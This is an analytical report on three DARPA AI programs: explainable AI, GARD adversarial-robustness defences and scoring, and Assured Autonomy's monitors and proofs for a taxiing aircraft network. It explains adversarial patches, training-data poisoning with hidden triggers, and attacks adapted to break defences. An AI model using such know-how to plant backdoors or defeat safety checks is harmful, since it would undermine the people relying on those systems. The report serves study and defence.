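Carnegie Mellon's tool was for people inspecting a classifier for signs of tampering. As of September 2020, a person using it did better than the automated systems then available. Developers and inspectors may be easier to help than the program's intended users, because they have time to investigate and often know enough to question what they see.

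The program's other main product was the XAI Toolkit, a public website that collects the teams' code, papers and reports, and lessons from the program. In 2016 DARPA had hoped for an open architecture in which people could easily add or replace components from different sources. The toolkit that Gunning and colleagues described is instead a collection of separate contributions. That was a natural result of letting eleven teams work on different problems, but newcomers must work out which tool, if any, suits their own problem.

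### Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Both of the program's managers and the leader of its evaluation team helped write the 2021 retrospective, so they were judging their own work. They presented it as an editorial with no new data, and the journal accepted it three weeks after submission. The retrospective is optimistic in tone and even says that fears of an AI catastrophe had faded, but its claims about users are fairly modest. It concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that measuring an explanation's effectiveness still needed much more work.

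Independent reviews give a better idea of how much explanations help, although they cover the wider field and do not evaluate DARPA's systems. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. On average, people who had an AI's advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who had the advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice.

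Even that small gain may be overstated, because Haag found that studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger improvements. The review also found that the type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it highlighted important features, gave similar examples, or described what would have changed the answer. These categories don't match DARPA's three strategies, but the result suggests that a contest between the strategies might not have produced a clear winner.

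Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review, which had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. They asked whether it mattered that most participants never found out if their answers were right.

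Feedback seems to matter a great deal when the AI gives explanations. Without feedback on their answers, people given explanations scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI working alone (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48 below). With feedback, they scored 0.3 above, but the interval ran from 0.18 below to 0.48 above, so the true effect could be zero. Perhaps feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

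The score compares a person and an AI working together with whichever of them did better alone, so a negative score doesn't show that people would have done better without the explanation. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none varied it as part of the experiment, so those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

Explanations can also do harm by making people too willing to accept the AI's answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with explanations written by a large language model. People who saw only the AI's predictions were fairly good at telling right ones from wrong ones. Adding explanations made people follow the AI more often, but their reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones, and their average accuracy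 did not improve.

This seems to conflict with the program's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The findings could both be true, because the explanations were different. A heat map can reveal that a classifier was relying on the background of a picture, which gives the user a reason to doubt it, whereas a fluent paragraph in favour of the wrong answer encourages the user to accept it. This is only a guess, since nobody has tested the program's explanations and the newer ones on the same task.

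Other research suggests that the style of explanation also matters. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted others' incomes. When the AI was right, explanations based on similar examples led to more accurate decisions than having no AI. Explanations that listed important features tended to increase over-reliance when the AI was wrong. This fits poorly with Haag's finding that the type of explanation made no significant difference, but an average over many tasks can hide differences that matter in one of them.

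The evidence from medicine is more encouraging, though still mixed. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that members of the public made more accurate decisions about radiology reports when they had an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found eleven in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and relevant, good-quality explanations were one factor that helped. But three of the eleven also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

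The military work that XAI was meant to support often involves time pressure and a lack of feedback. A drone operator may have only seconds to act on a recommendation, and an intelligence analyst may never learn whether an event the system flagged was real. Explanations seem to work best for people who can check them and learn from the results, so DARPA's intended users were among the hardest to help.

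## What did GARD promise on adversarial robustness, and how much was delivered?

Unlike XAI, which ended without a common test for its teams, GARD had one from the start, with formulas for scoring a defence and numerical targets for each phase. That should make it the easiest of the three programs to judge, but DARPA does not seem to have published the final scores, and some targets were impossible to reach whenever the standard defence already worked moderately well. GARD delivered useful public tools for testing defences. It is much less clear how good its own defences were, and in 2023 its manager said the theory still had a long way to go.

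### Two ways to deceive a model

Adversarial inputs target a trained model. Some contain noise too faint for a person to notice. In a well-known example that Draper mentioned to the Open Source Initiative, such noise made a system label a panda as a gibbon. Others contain a visible patch, such as a printed sticker. In *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, Turek said that a specially made sticker could cause a model to miss an object or mistake a tank for a school bus.

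Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with some of the training examples, so the model learns a hidden fault along with its ordinary skills. It may then pass its tests and fail only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Defenders must find the bad examples among thousands of good ones, or limit the damage they can do. GARD's teams could work on altered inputs, poisoned data or both.

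Attackers also differ in what they know. In the GARD announcement, DARPA distinguished between those who know every detail of a model, those who can only send it inputs and see its answers, and those who have no access and know little about it. Keeping a model's design secret doesn't protect it from the last group, which DARPA thought researchers had neglected. DARPA also wanted more work on attacks that use physical objects, such as a sticker on a sign. A defence that looks for tampering with an image file can't help against these, because the sticker was there before the camera took the picture.

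### What DARPA asked for

Researchers had proposed dozens of defences by 2019, but new attacks kept defeating them. In budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon called the existing defences "brittle" and blamed weak testing and a focus on individual attack methods.

DARPA saw adversarial training as one promising defence. Developers show the model altered inputs during training so that it learns to classify them correctly. This protects against any method of attack that keeps its changes within a chosen size. DARPA complained that it was slow and protected only against the kinds of change the developers had measured. A model that has learned to ignore faint noise across a whole picture may still be fooled by a sticker, which changes a small area a lot.

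DARPA gave GARD three aims:

- **Theory.** Teams were to explain why models are vulnerable and work out how much protection a defence could offer against an attacker with given knowledge and computing power. Some theorists had already suggested that deep neural networks would always be open to attack, so this work might have shown that the other aims were partly out of reach.
- **General defences.** DARPA called this the heart of the program. Each defence had to handle still images and either sound or video, and it had to cover tasks such as locating objects as well as naming them. DARPA excluded defences against a single attack and methods that could only detect an attack.
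- **A testbed.** DARPA wanted to test defences in realistic scenarios with large sets of data, at least one of them physical in each phase. The scenarios would begin with a single sensor, move on to several sensors of the same kind, and end with mixtures such as sound and video together.

Intel and Georgia Tech's project shows what a general defence might look like. Intel (2020) said the team would use "spatial, temporal and semantic coherence" to improve object detection in the first phase. Real objects usually stay put or move smoothly from one video frame to the next, and tend to appear in places that make sense. A detector that checks for this could flag a bus that appears in the middle of a field for a single frame as suspicious, whatever attack produced it.

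DARPA barred defence teams from building the testbed and planned for a government evaluator to design the scenarios and run the tests. This separation removed a conflict of interest, because a team that builds its own test may unintentionally favour its own defence.

But DARPA promised ample notice of the test scenarios and invited teams to help choose them. The government would also settle the list of attacks before each evaluation. Attackers give no such notice, so a good score could overstate how well a defence would cope with an attack its designers had not prepared for.

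### How DARPA planned to score a defence

The scores combine four measurements of a model's accuracy:

| Symbol | Is the model under attack? | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| N | No | None |
| P | Yes | None |
| B | Yes | A standard defence, called the baseline |
| M | Yes | The new defence |

DARPA used them to define two measures:

Defense Figure of Merit = (M − P) / (N − P)

Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense = (M − P) / (B − P)

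The figure of merit is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores, so a defence that restores all of it scores 1. The improvement ratio is the accuracy that the new defence restores divided by the accuracy that the baseline restores.

DARPA had a good reason to divide by the damage the attack does. It warned that teams could game a simpler measure, N − M (the accuracy still missing once the defence is in place), by choosing a weak attack. If an attack lowers accuracy only from 90% to 88%, a defence that does nothing looks excellent on N − M, with two points missing, but its figure of merit is 0.

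The targets rose steeply from phase to phase. Even a perfect defence could meet the ratio target only if the baseline recovered little. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the formulas, show the most the baseline could recover.

| Phase | Figure of merit, all inputs | Ratio, images | Ratio, sound and video | Baseline must recover less than, images | Baseline must recover less than, sound and video |
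|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.3 | above 1.3 | above 1.3 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | above 0.7 | above 2 | above 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | above 0.95 | above 3 | above 100 | 33% | 1% |

Suppose an image model is 90% accurate without an attack (N = 90) and 10% accurate under one (P = 10). The baseline raises accuracy under attack to 40% (B = 40), and a new defence raises it to 58% (M = 58). The figure of merit is 48/80, or 0.6, and the ratio is 48/30, or 1.6. The new defence passes phase 1 on both measures but fails phase 2 on both.

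If the new defence were perfect, the model would still be 90% accurate under attack. The figure of merit would be 1, but the ratio would be only 80/30, or 2.67. The final target for images was above 3, which would require more than 100% accuracy under attack.

The same thing happens with other numbers, because the ratio equals the figure of merit divided by the share of lost accuracy that the baseline recovers. A perfect defence has a figure of merit of 1, so a baseline that recovers a third of the loss limits the ratio to 3, and one that recovers half limits it to 2. The final image target was therefore out of reach whenever the baseline recovered a third or more of the lost accuracy, unless a defence made the model more accurate under attack than the undefended model was without an attack.

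The final target for sound and video could be met only if the baseline recovered less than 1% of the loss. DARPA may have set the target that high because it expected the baselines to achieve almost nothing. It noted in the announcement that researchers had done far less work on sound than on images, and had published no physical attacks on sound systems or defences against them.

But a ratio becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. If an attack costs a speaker-identification system 80 points of accuracy, a perfect defence scores 114 and passes against a baseline that recovers 0.7 points, but scores 89 and fails against one that recovers 0.9. In a test of 100 recordings, each recording changes accuracy by one point, so the test could not measure the 0.2-point difference between these baselines.

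Another problem is that neither formula includes the defended model's accuracy when it isn't under attack, so a team could have met both targets with a defence that made the model noticeably less accurate in normal use. Draper said that developers always give up a little accuracy to make a system more robust. That loss matters a lot to a buyer, because most systems will not be under attack most of the time.

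DARPA also wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of the scores from random samples of inputs. It probably meant that a defence should reach the target on 90% of the samples. Taken literally, the rule requires only the best 10% to reach the target, which is far easier.

DARPA planned to judge defences on more than the targets. It would also consider how much computing and energy a defence used and what kinds of error it made, and it accepted that a team could beat a target with a method that needed too many resources to be practical. This flexibility would have let a sensible manager overlook a team's failure to meet an unreachable target. It also means that a statement that GARD met its targets would be hard to interpret without the underlying numbers.

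### What happens with real baselines

The choice of baseline affects the ratio as much as the new defence does. DARPA gave a form of adversarial training as an example of a baseline, but left implementation to the team building the testbed, Armory, which is public. *Scenarios*, the page that describes Armory's tests, lists much simpler baselines. The baseline is JPEG compression for most of the image tests and MP3 compression for speech recognition. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can remove some tampering.

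Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives results for object detection models on two sets of images, one of street scenes and one of overhead views. These are reference results for undefended models and models defended with JPEG compression, not the scores of any GARD team. The measure is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a model finds and labels objects. The last column of the table below gives the ratio for a perfect defence, calculated with DARPA's formula.

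| Images and attack | No attack (N) | Attack, no defence (P) | Attack, JPEG compression (B) | Ratio for a perfect defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, colour and depth, milder patch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| Street, colour and depth, stronger patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| Street, colour only, milder patch | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | Negative |
| Overhead, colour and depth, stronger patch | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 26 |

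In the first row, compression recovers nearly all of the lost precision, so even a perfect defence would miss the phase 1 target of 1.3. In the second row, a defence would need to restore only a little over half of the lost precision to beat the final ratio target of 3. Both rows use the same images and baseline, but the attack in the second is stronger. That made the target easier to reach because compression recovered much less of the lost precision.

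In the third row, compression makes the model worse under attack, so the denominator is negative and any defence that helps gets a negative score. Armory's figures have only two decimal places, so the true ratio behind the 26 in the last row could be anywhere from about 17 to 52. Testing on only 20 images adds further uncertainty.

Compression also failed as a baseline in other tests. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, the standard defence raised the speech recognition word error rate under one attack from 0.46 to 0.53. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, one patch attack succeeded 99% of the time with or without the defence. The formula divides by zero if a baseline recovers none of the performance lost to an attack.

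The government evaluator may have used other baselines for the official scores. With adversarial training as the baseline, fewer ratios would probably have been negative. But a stronger baseline also lowers the highest ratio a new defence can achieve, so the original problem would have occurred more often. The figure of merit has neither problem because it doesn't use a baseline, so it would have been the better measure.

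This doesn't mean the teams did poor work, but it does weaken a common argument for DARPA's way of running research, that measurable targets let a manager see which teams deserve more money. A manager who cut teams for missing the final image target might have cut the best ones. Anyone could have found the limit on the ratio with a few lines of algebra before the announcement came out.

### Which attacks should count?

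Both measures also depend on the attack the evaluator uses. DARPA said GARD would use only published attacks and that inventing new ones was out of scope. The testbed team could adapt a published attack to fit a scenario, for example by moving it from a digital image to a physical object, and add new attacks as other researchers published them.

The research community expects more than tests against published attacks. A published attack usually predates the defence, so it can fail for reasons a determined attacker would soon get round. Researchers therefore try to break each defence with an attack adapted to it. In the worked example, the new defence held accuracy at 58% and had a figure of merit of 0.6. If an adapted attack cut accuracy to 20%, the figure of merit would fall to 0.125, and the defence would do worse than the baseline originally did.

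*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack adapted to AI-Guardian, a defence from a paper accepted at a leading security venue. The attack reduced the protected model's accuracy to 0%. According to the paper, this failure was predictable because the original evaluation had departed from an established checklist for testing defences. Researchers publish hundreds of defences every year, and prestigious conferences had accepted similarly broken ones before.

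DARPA did not give its reasons for the rule in the announcement, but there are reasonable arguments for it. A fixed list of attacks lets an evaluator compare teams fairly, whereas adapted attacks vary with the skill and effort of whoever makes them. Adapting an attack to each of a dozen or so defences twice a year would also take a lot of expert time. DARPA may also not have wanted a public program on defending AI systems to produce new ways of attacking them.

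Still, the rule fits badly with GARD's purpose. DARPA mainly criticised earlier defences for working only against the attacks their designers had in mind. A team that knows the list of attacks in advance has a reason to design for that list. Adding newly published attacks helps, but those attacks will usually target other people's defences.

In practice, the program seems to have moved towards adapted attacks. Armory includes "adaptive attacks" in its tests of image classification and speaker identification. APRICOT, an early collection of test images, contains photographs of printed patches, so nobody can alter the patches to suit a new defence. A later collection, Dynamic APRICOT, has green screens in place of the patches, along with information about the lighting. Evaluators can use these to insert a new patch digitally and make it look like part of the original scene. The collection covers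 15 scenes, with three shapes of screen at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. Armory later used the same green-screen method for street scenes and video.

Armory still lacked some results from attacks adapted to the defence. For the stronger patch on colour-only images, it gives no score with JPEG compression in place, because the attack could not be adapted to the software version of that defence. Leaving the score out was the right decision, since an attack that ignored the defence could have made compression look much more effective than it was.

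### What GARD produced

There seems to be no public record of how GARD's teams scored against the phase 3 targets. DARPA's summary of GARD lists its products but no scores. Turek told CSIS in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", some of them with researchers at Google, but he gave no figures. The teams' technical reports to DARPA may contain the results, but until someone publishes them, Turek's claim rests on his word as a senior official of the agency that paid for the work.

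It is much easier to check the tools. In DARPA (2021), a statement issued about halfway through the program, the agency announced four of them:

| Product | What it provides | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Armory | A testbed for repeatable trials of defences against known attacks | People who test and evaluate AI systems |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | A software library of attacks and defences | Developers building AI systems |
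| APRICOT | Photographs of real scenes containing printed adversarial patches | Researchers working on object detection |
| Google Research Self-Study | Deliberately flawed defences, for practice | Researchers learning to evaluate defences |

Armory's tests cover object detection, video tracking, speech recognition, the classification of land from radar and optical images, and several kinds of poisoned training data. It compares poisoning defences with a filter that removes training examples at random and with a "perfect" filter. The two filters are more useful than a single baseline because they give a tester some idea of the worst and best results to expect.

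DARPA had also wanted image collections on the scale of ImageNet, which has more than a million images. The largest image collection in Armory whose size is listed has 352,000 training images, and some other Armory tests use small academic collections of the kind DARPA had criticised. Armory does better on realism, because its green-screen images and its images combining colour with depth are closer to what a vehicle or drone would encounter than small pictures with faint noise added.

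ART began outside GARD as a way for academics to share their work, and DARPA paid to improve and extend it. Armory relies heavily on ART's library of attacks. Extending ART was probably a better use of money than starting again, since people already knew the library, but it makes it harder to say how much of ART would exist without DARPA.

APRICOT also dates from the start of GARD or earlier. *APRICOT* (2019), the paper that introduced it, came out in December 2019, the month GARD's work was due to begin, so the researchers must have taken most of the photographs before then. They printed patches meant to make detectors report objects that were not there, placed them in real scenes and photographed them. The patches targeted ten kinds of object and three detection models. According to the paper, APRICOT was the first public collection of physical adversarial patches in realistic settings.

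Other researchers have built on APRICOT. *Segment and Complete* (2021) reports that the dataset has 1,011 images of 60 different patches, and adds a companion set, APRICOT-Mask, that marks where each patch is. The paper also proposes a defence that finds a patch, completes its outline and removes it from the picture. This defence addresses a whole class of attack rather than one particular patch, the kind of generality DARPA wanted. But it would do little against faint noise across an entire image, because there is no patch to remove.

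Google's teaching material may be the most original of the four products. Each of its flawed defences uses an idea that researchers commonly try, and the exercise is to work out why it fails. DARPA explained that developers often believed a defence would work against many attacks, then found that a small change defeated it. In the same statement, Draper compared GARD with cryptography, where researchers improve their methods by letting others try to break them. This is a good argument for adapted attacks, and it suggests that DARPA's thinking had moved on from the rule in the program's announcement.

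The theory fell short of DARPA's hopes. In 2023, about a year before GARD ended, Draper told the Open Source Initiative that practice was ahead of theory and that researchers still lacked a deep understanding of the threats and their limits. He again compared the field with cryptography, where an engineer can relate an encryption key's length to the security it provides. GARD's theorists were producing papers, but nobody could do the equivalent for a defended image model. Without such a result, a tester can report only which attacks a defence has survived so far.

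### Can a defence last?

At GARD's launch, Siegelmann said in a DARPA statement that machine learning had to be safe and "incapable of being deceived". Draper, who took over shortly before the research began, was more modest. He told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think any single defence would be "perfect forever", because no defence in computer security ever had been. He expected attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other, and hoped developers would use ART to install new defences as researchers produced them.

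Draper's goal is more realistic, but defences that need constant updating require continued funding, which DARPA is poorly suited to provide. A permanent defence could have been finished in four years and handed over. Draper hoped that an open-source community led by IBM and Two Six Technologies, the company behind Armory, would take over. Two Six Technologies said in *armory library*, its documentation for a successor to Armory, that it would archive the original GARD version during 2024 and stop developing it.

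Research since then supports Draper's view. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) cites at least eight defences or detection methods from 2019 to 2024 for patches alone, including *Segment and Complete*. Researchers would have had less reason to keep proposing new methods if an early one had solved the problem. But the number of papers is weak evidence by itself, because later methods may be large improvements.

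*ARMOR++* (2026) provides a more direct result. It studies models that detect deepfakes, which are images generated or altered with AI. One detector had gone through adversarial training and still classified 94.6% of ordinary images correctly. The study's new attack succeeded against it about 20% of the time (95% interval 17% to 23%), compared with about 6% for the strongest conventional attack tested. With a different defence, random image resizing, the rates were 28% and 9%.

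Adversarial training helped, since most of the attacks failed. But an evaluator who had only the older attack would have judged the detector more than three times as secure as it was against the newer one. The newer attack was not adapted to either defence, so an adapted attack could succeed more often. *ARMOR++* cautions that any broader claim about robustness would need adapted tests. The result concerns one kind of detector, and other image models may do better or worse.

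The study used adversarial training as a representative defence. DARPA had pointed out the limits of that method in 2019 and asked for a new generation of defences to replace it, but seven years later researchers were still using adversarial training as a standard point of comparison.

Laboratory results can also exaggerate the danger. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the announcement for a later program, still described AI models as brittle, but noted that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks under controlled conditions, often with full access to the model and exact control of its inputs. An adversarial patch in the field has to work in changing light and weather, from different angles, and on a camera that may be moving. DARPA called it an open question whether attacks would be as effective there as in the laboratory.

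## What did Assured Autonomy establish about vehicles that learn?

Engineers in Assured Autonomy showed that checks around a neural network could keep a test vehicle safe in some situations where the network alone would have failed. Proving safety mathematically was harder. Researchers could prove that a small network would keep an aircraft on a runway, but only for a modelled set of camera images. In simulated tests, the best version of Boeing's taxiing system broke its safety rule about one time in seven. DARPA does not seem to have published a final evaluation of the program.

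### Why the older rules don't fit

Software for civil aircraft has to meet a standard called DO-178C. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), from the Collins Aerospace team, explains that developers must show that the software meets its requirements and does nothing else. They write tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that the tests never reached, because that code might do something that the requirements don't include.

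This check reveals very little about a neural network. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and nearly all of it runs for every input, so a few tests can cover all of it. The network's behaviour depends on numbers it learned from data, and engineers can't trace those numbers back to a requirement. Neema, the program's first manager, made the same point in slides for a panel, ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), writing "Data is the specification!" and calling the usual measures of test coverage meaningless for such systems.

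The rules also depend on the system staying the same. According to Collins Aerospace, civil certification requires engineers to completely specify and verify a component's correct behaviour before it enters service, and military buyers refer to the civil rules. If a component keeps learning in service, that verification could become out of date.

A network that has stopped learning can have a similar problem, because its surroundings may differ from its training data. The program's best-documented example, described in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), is an aircraft taxiing network that developers had trained beforehand. Much of the program's evidence concerns vehicles that had already learned rather than vehicles that were still learning.

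### Continual assurance

DARPA's answer was continual assurance, the provisional safety case that engineers keep updating while the machine is in use. In Neema's design, some of the evidence counted only while certain conditions held. For example, a test in daylight may support the claim that a vehicle steers safely, but it is poor evidence at dusk. Monitors on the vehicle check those conditions, so the safety argument can change when they no longer hold.

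Neema's slides show three technical parts of the work and a further group that supplied the vehicles. The table lists the main teams as of January 2021.

| Part | What the teams worked on | Main teams |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Proofs, simulated tests and ways to generate monitors | Collins Aerospace with Stanford, Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania, Berkeley, HRL, Imperial, Galois |
| Operation | Detecting trouble and recovering from it | Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Pennsylvania, Collins Aerospace, Galois |
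| Assurance cases | Building the safety argument and measuring its strength | SGT, Vanderbilt, Collins Aerospace, Pennsylvania |
| Vehicles | Realistic problems and places to test solutions | Boeing (air), Northrop Grumman (underwater), an Army vehicle centre with HRL (ground) |

Galois, a software company, worked with four universities. According to Galois' *Assured Learning*, they planned to train networks so that they were provably correct, and to write monitors in a language Galois had created with NASA. SRI, a research institute, received $2.02 million and developed TrinityAI, which SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy* describes as a response to problems of trust, adversarial attack and interpretability.

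### Testing Boeing's taxiing aircraft

Boeing built an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller turns those two estimates into a steering angle. The process repeats with a new picture as the aircraft moves.

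The network's size differs between published descriptions. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet as having 24 layers, while *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* describes a taxiing network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The researchers probably worked with different versions.

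Boeing's main safety requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested whether the aircraft met it in a flight simulator, using VerifAI, Berkeley's toolkit for finding failures in AI systems. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team had to find gaps in the training data on its own.

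VerifAI varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and direction. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, the team relaxed the rule to give it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres. It then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The original system met this rule in only 55% of more than 4,000 runs.

Some of TaxiNet's failures had obvious causes. It did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway where a crossing runway hid the markings. Its poor performance on clear afternoons was more surprising, because the pictures were bright and sharp. The team suspected the aircraft's shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

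They also replaced TaxiNet's estimates with the aircraft's true position and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft then met the rule every time, so the fault lay in the network and not in the controller. Knowing this, the team retrained the network in several ways:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
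| Retrained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra emphasis on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The biggest improvement came from a fairly ordinary remedy, more varied training images. More targeted fixes had side effects. The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. When the team instead trained the 82% version further with pictures of the crossing added to its training set, its success rate fell to 73%. Engineers therefore need to retest the whole system after each repair.

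Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though they noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. They also tested the system rather than proving it safe, so even a perfect score would not have ruled out failure in conditions they had not tried.

### Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway

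A proof has to cover every case within stated limits. Researchers usually do this by calculating which states the vehicle could reach. They start with a range of positions and work out a set that contains every steering command the network could give. They use that set to work out everywhere the vehicle could go next, then repeat the process. If these calculated states never overlap with an unsafe region, the vehicle cannot enter it. An overlap is inconclusive, because the calculation deliberately includes more states than the vehicle can reach.

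Cameras make this very difficult. A controller that receives only a position and a heading has two inputs. Dividing each into 128 ranges gives 16,384 combinations, which a computer can check one by one. A picture of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 inputs, and dividing each into just two ranges gives about 340 trillion trillion trillion combinations. Most of these would look nothing like a runway, but nobody can write a rule that picks out the ones that do.

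Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, worked around this for a small taxiing network. They trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variations, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They joined the two networks, so the combined network had four inputs instead of 128.

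The controller in their study used a simple rule:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the network's estimate of the distance from the centreline in metres, θ is its estimate of the heading error in degrees, and φ is the steering angle. A one-metre error in p therefore changes the steering angle by 0.74 degrees.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any starting point between its edges, provided its heading error was reasonably small. If the error was less than 10 degrees, the aircraft would be near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. This is a much stronger result than a high score in simulation, because it covers every path the aircraft could take under the study's assumptions.

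But the proof applies only to images that the second network can generate, so it depends on how well that network learned what runways look like. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and left other weather and times of day for future work. They also excluded extreme values of the two extra numbers, because the network often generated flawed images at those values.

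This result also can't count as a direct product of the program, because NASA and the National Science Foundation funded it. The researchers did work at Stanford, however, which was part of the Collins Aerospace team. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a different study of TaxiNet, likewise identifies the camera and the network as the main difficulty. It reduces the network's output to a small number of possible positions, which makes analysis easier but loses detail.

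### Catching trouble while the vehicle is moving

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace accepted that TaxiNet might make errors and tried to limit the consequences. Their system also estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, from a conventional program that looked for the centreline, and from motion sensors. It used the estimate with the highest confidence. If the aircraft seemed to be drifting too far, the system slowed or stopped it. Slowing down gave TaxiNet and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which could prevent an unnecessary stop.

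The team used formal proof for the parts that chose a monitor and decided how to respond. These parts followed written rules, so engineers could specify exactly what they should do. This was a sensible use of proof because no one had to prove that TaxiNet was right about every picture.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and then ran it at 4 p.m. in the simulator. In another test, they trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

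Cofer did not report how often the monitors slowed or stopped an aircraft that was in no danger, even though avoiding unnecessary stops was one of the team's stated goals. A monitor that always ordered a stop would prevent every runway departure but make the aircraft unusable, so without a false-alarm rate it is hard to tell how useful the system would be at a busy airport.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem because cameras take so many pictures. If a monitor checked 20 images a second, judged each separately, and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would give a false alarm about every eight minutes.

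Vanderbilt's monitors addressed this by combining evidence from several comparisons. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, described one version that works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers train a network to compress familiar images and rebuild them. They set aside some other familiar images for comparison.
2. When a new image arrives, the monitor rebuilds it several times and measures the errors. Unfamiliar images usually produce larger errors.
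3. For each rebuilt image, the monitor calculates the share of the comparison images that had an error at least as large. If only 5 out of 1,000 did, the share is 0.005.
4. The monitor combines these shares into a single score, M, which becomes large when many of the shares are small.
5. It keeps a running total of the scores over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

The running total is S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + M(t−1) − δ). Subtracting the constant δ at each step moves the total back towards zero when the images are familiar, so one odd image won't necessarily cause an alarm.

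The team tried this on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car travelled at 90 to 100 km/h towards an obstacle about 100 metres away, and had to stop between 1 and 3 metres from it. The network was trained only on light rain, up to 20 on a scale of 100, and the monitor was meant to detect heavier rain. Karsai and colleagues reported short delays and few false alarms.

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but takes time. At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during a half-second delay, seven times the length of the 2-metre target zone. The simulated rain changed only the camera images. Real rain would also make the road slippery, so a late alarm would be more dangerous.

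These monitors check for unfamiliar inputs rather than mistakes. Karsai's *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* includes a rare but normal example among the possible explanations for an alarm. A monitor might also miss a mistake when the input is familiar. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet sometimes failed at times of day and in places where it usually did well, so a monitor might not flag those images.

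When a monitor detects a problem, the vehicle needs something safer to do. An aircraft on a runway can usually stop, but one in flight can't, so the Collins Aerospace team included a conventional avoidance function as a backup when it later worked on avoiding collisions. Cofer questioned whether engineers can make monitors and backups simpler to verify than the network itself. If they can't, the approach only moves the verification problem from the network to the monitors and backups.

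### A safety argument that can change

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers break that broad claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test or proof. Traditionally, they finish the case before the system enters service.

Vanderbilt University's ReSonAte framework recalculates risk while the vehicle operates. It uses bow-tie diagrams, which show a hazard's possible causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and safeguards in between. Sigdel writes in *Tools for Assured Autonomy* that the probabilities change with the state of the vehicle and its surroundings. The university's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* explains that the method also uses the monitors' output to check whether the guarantees made at design time still apply.

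*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses the example of an aircraft taxiing on a wet runway at dusk. If the centreline markings are hard to see or the controller malfunctions, the aircraft may drift too far sideways and then run off the edge. If a monitor reports that the markings have disappeared, the estimated risk should rise, and the system can slow the aircraft before it drifts.

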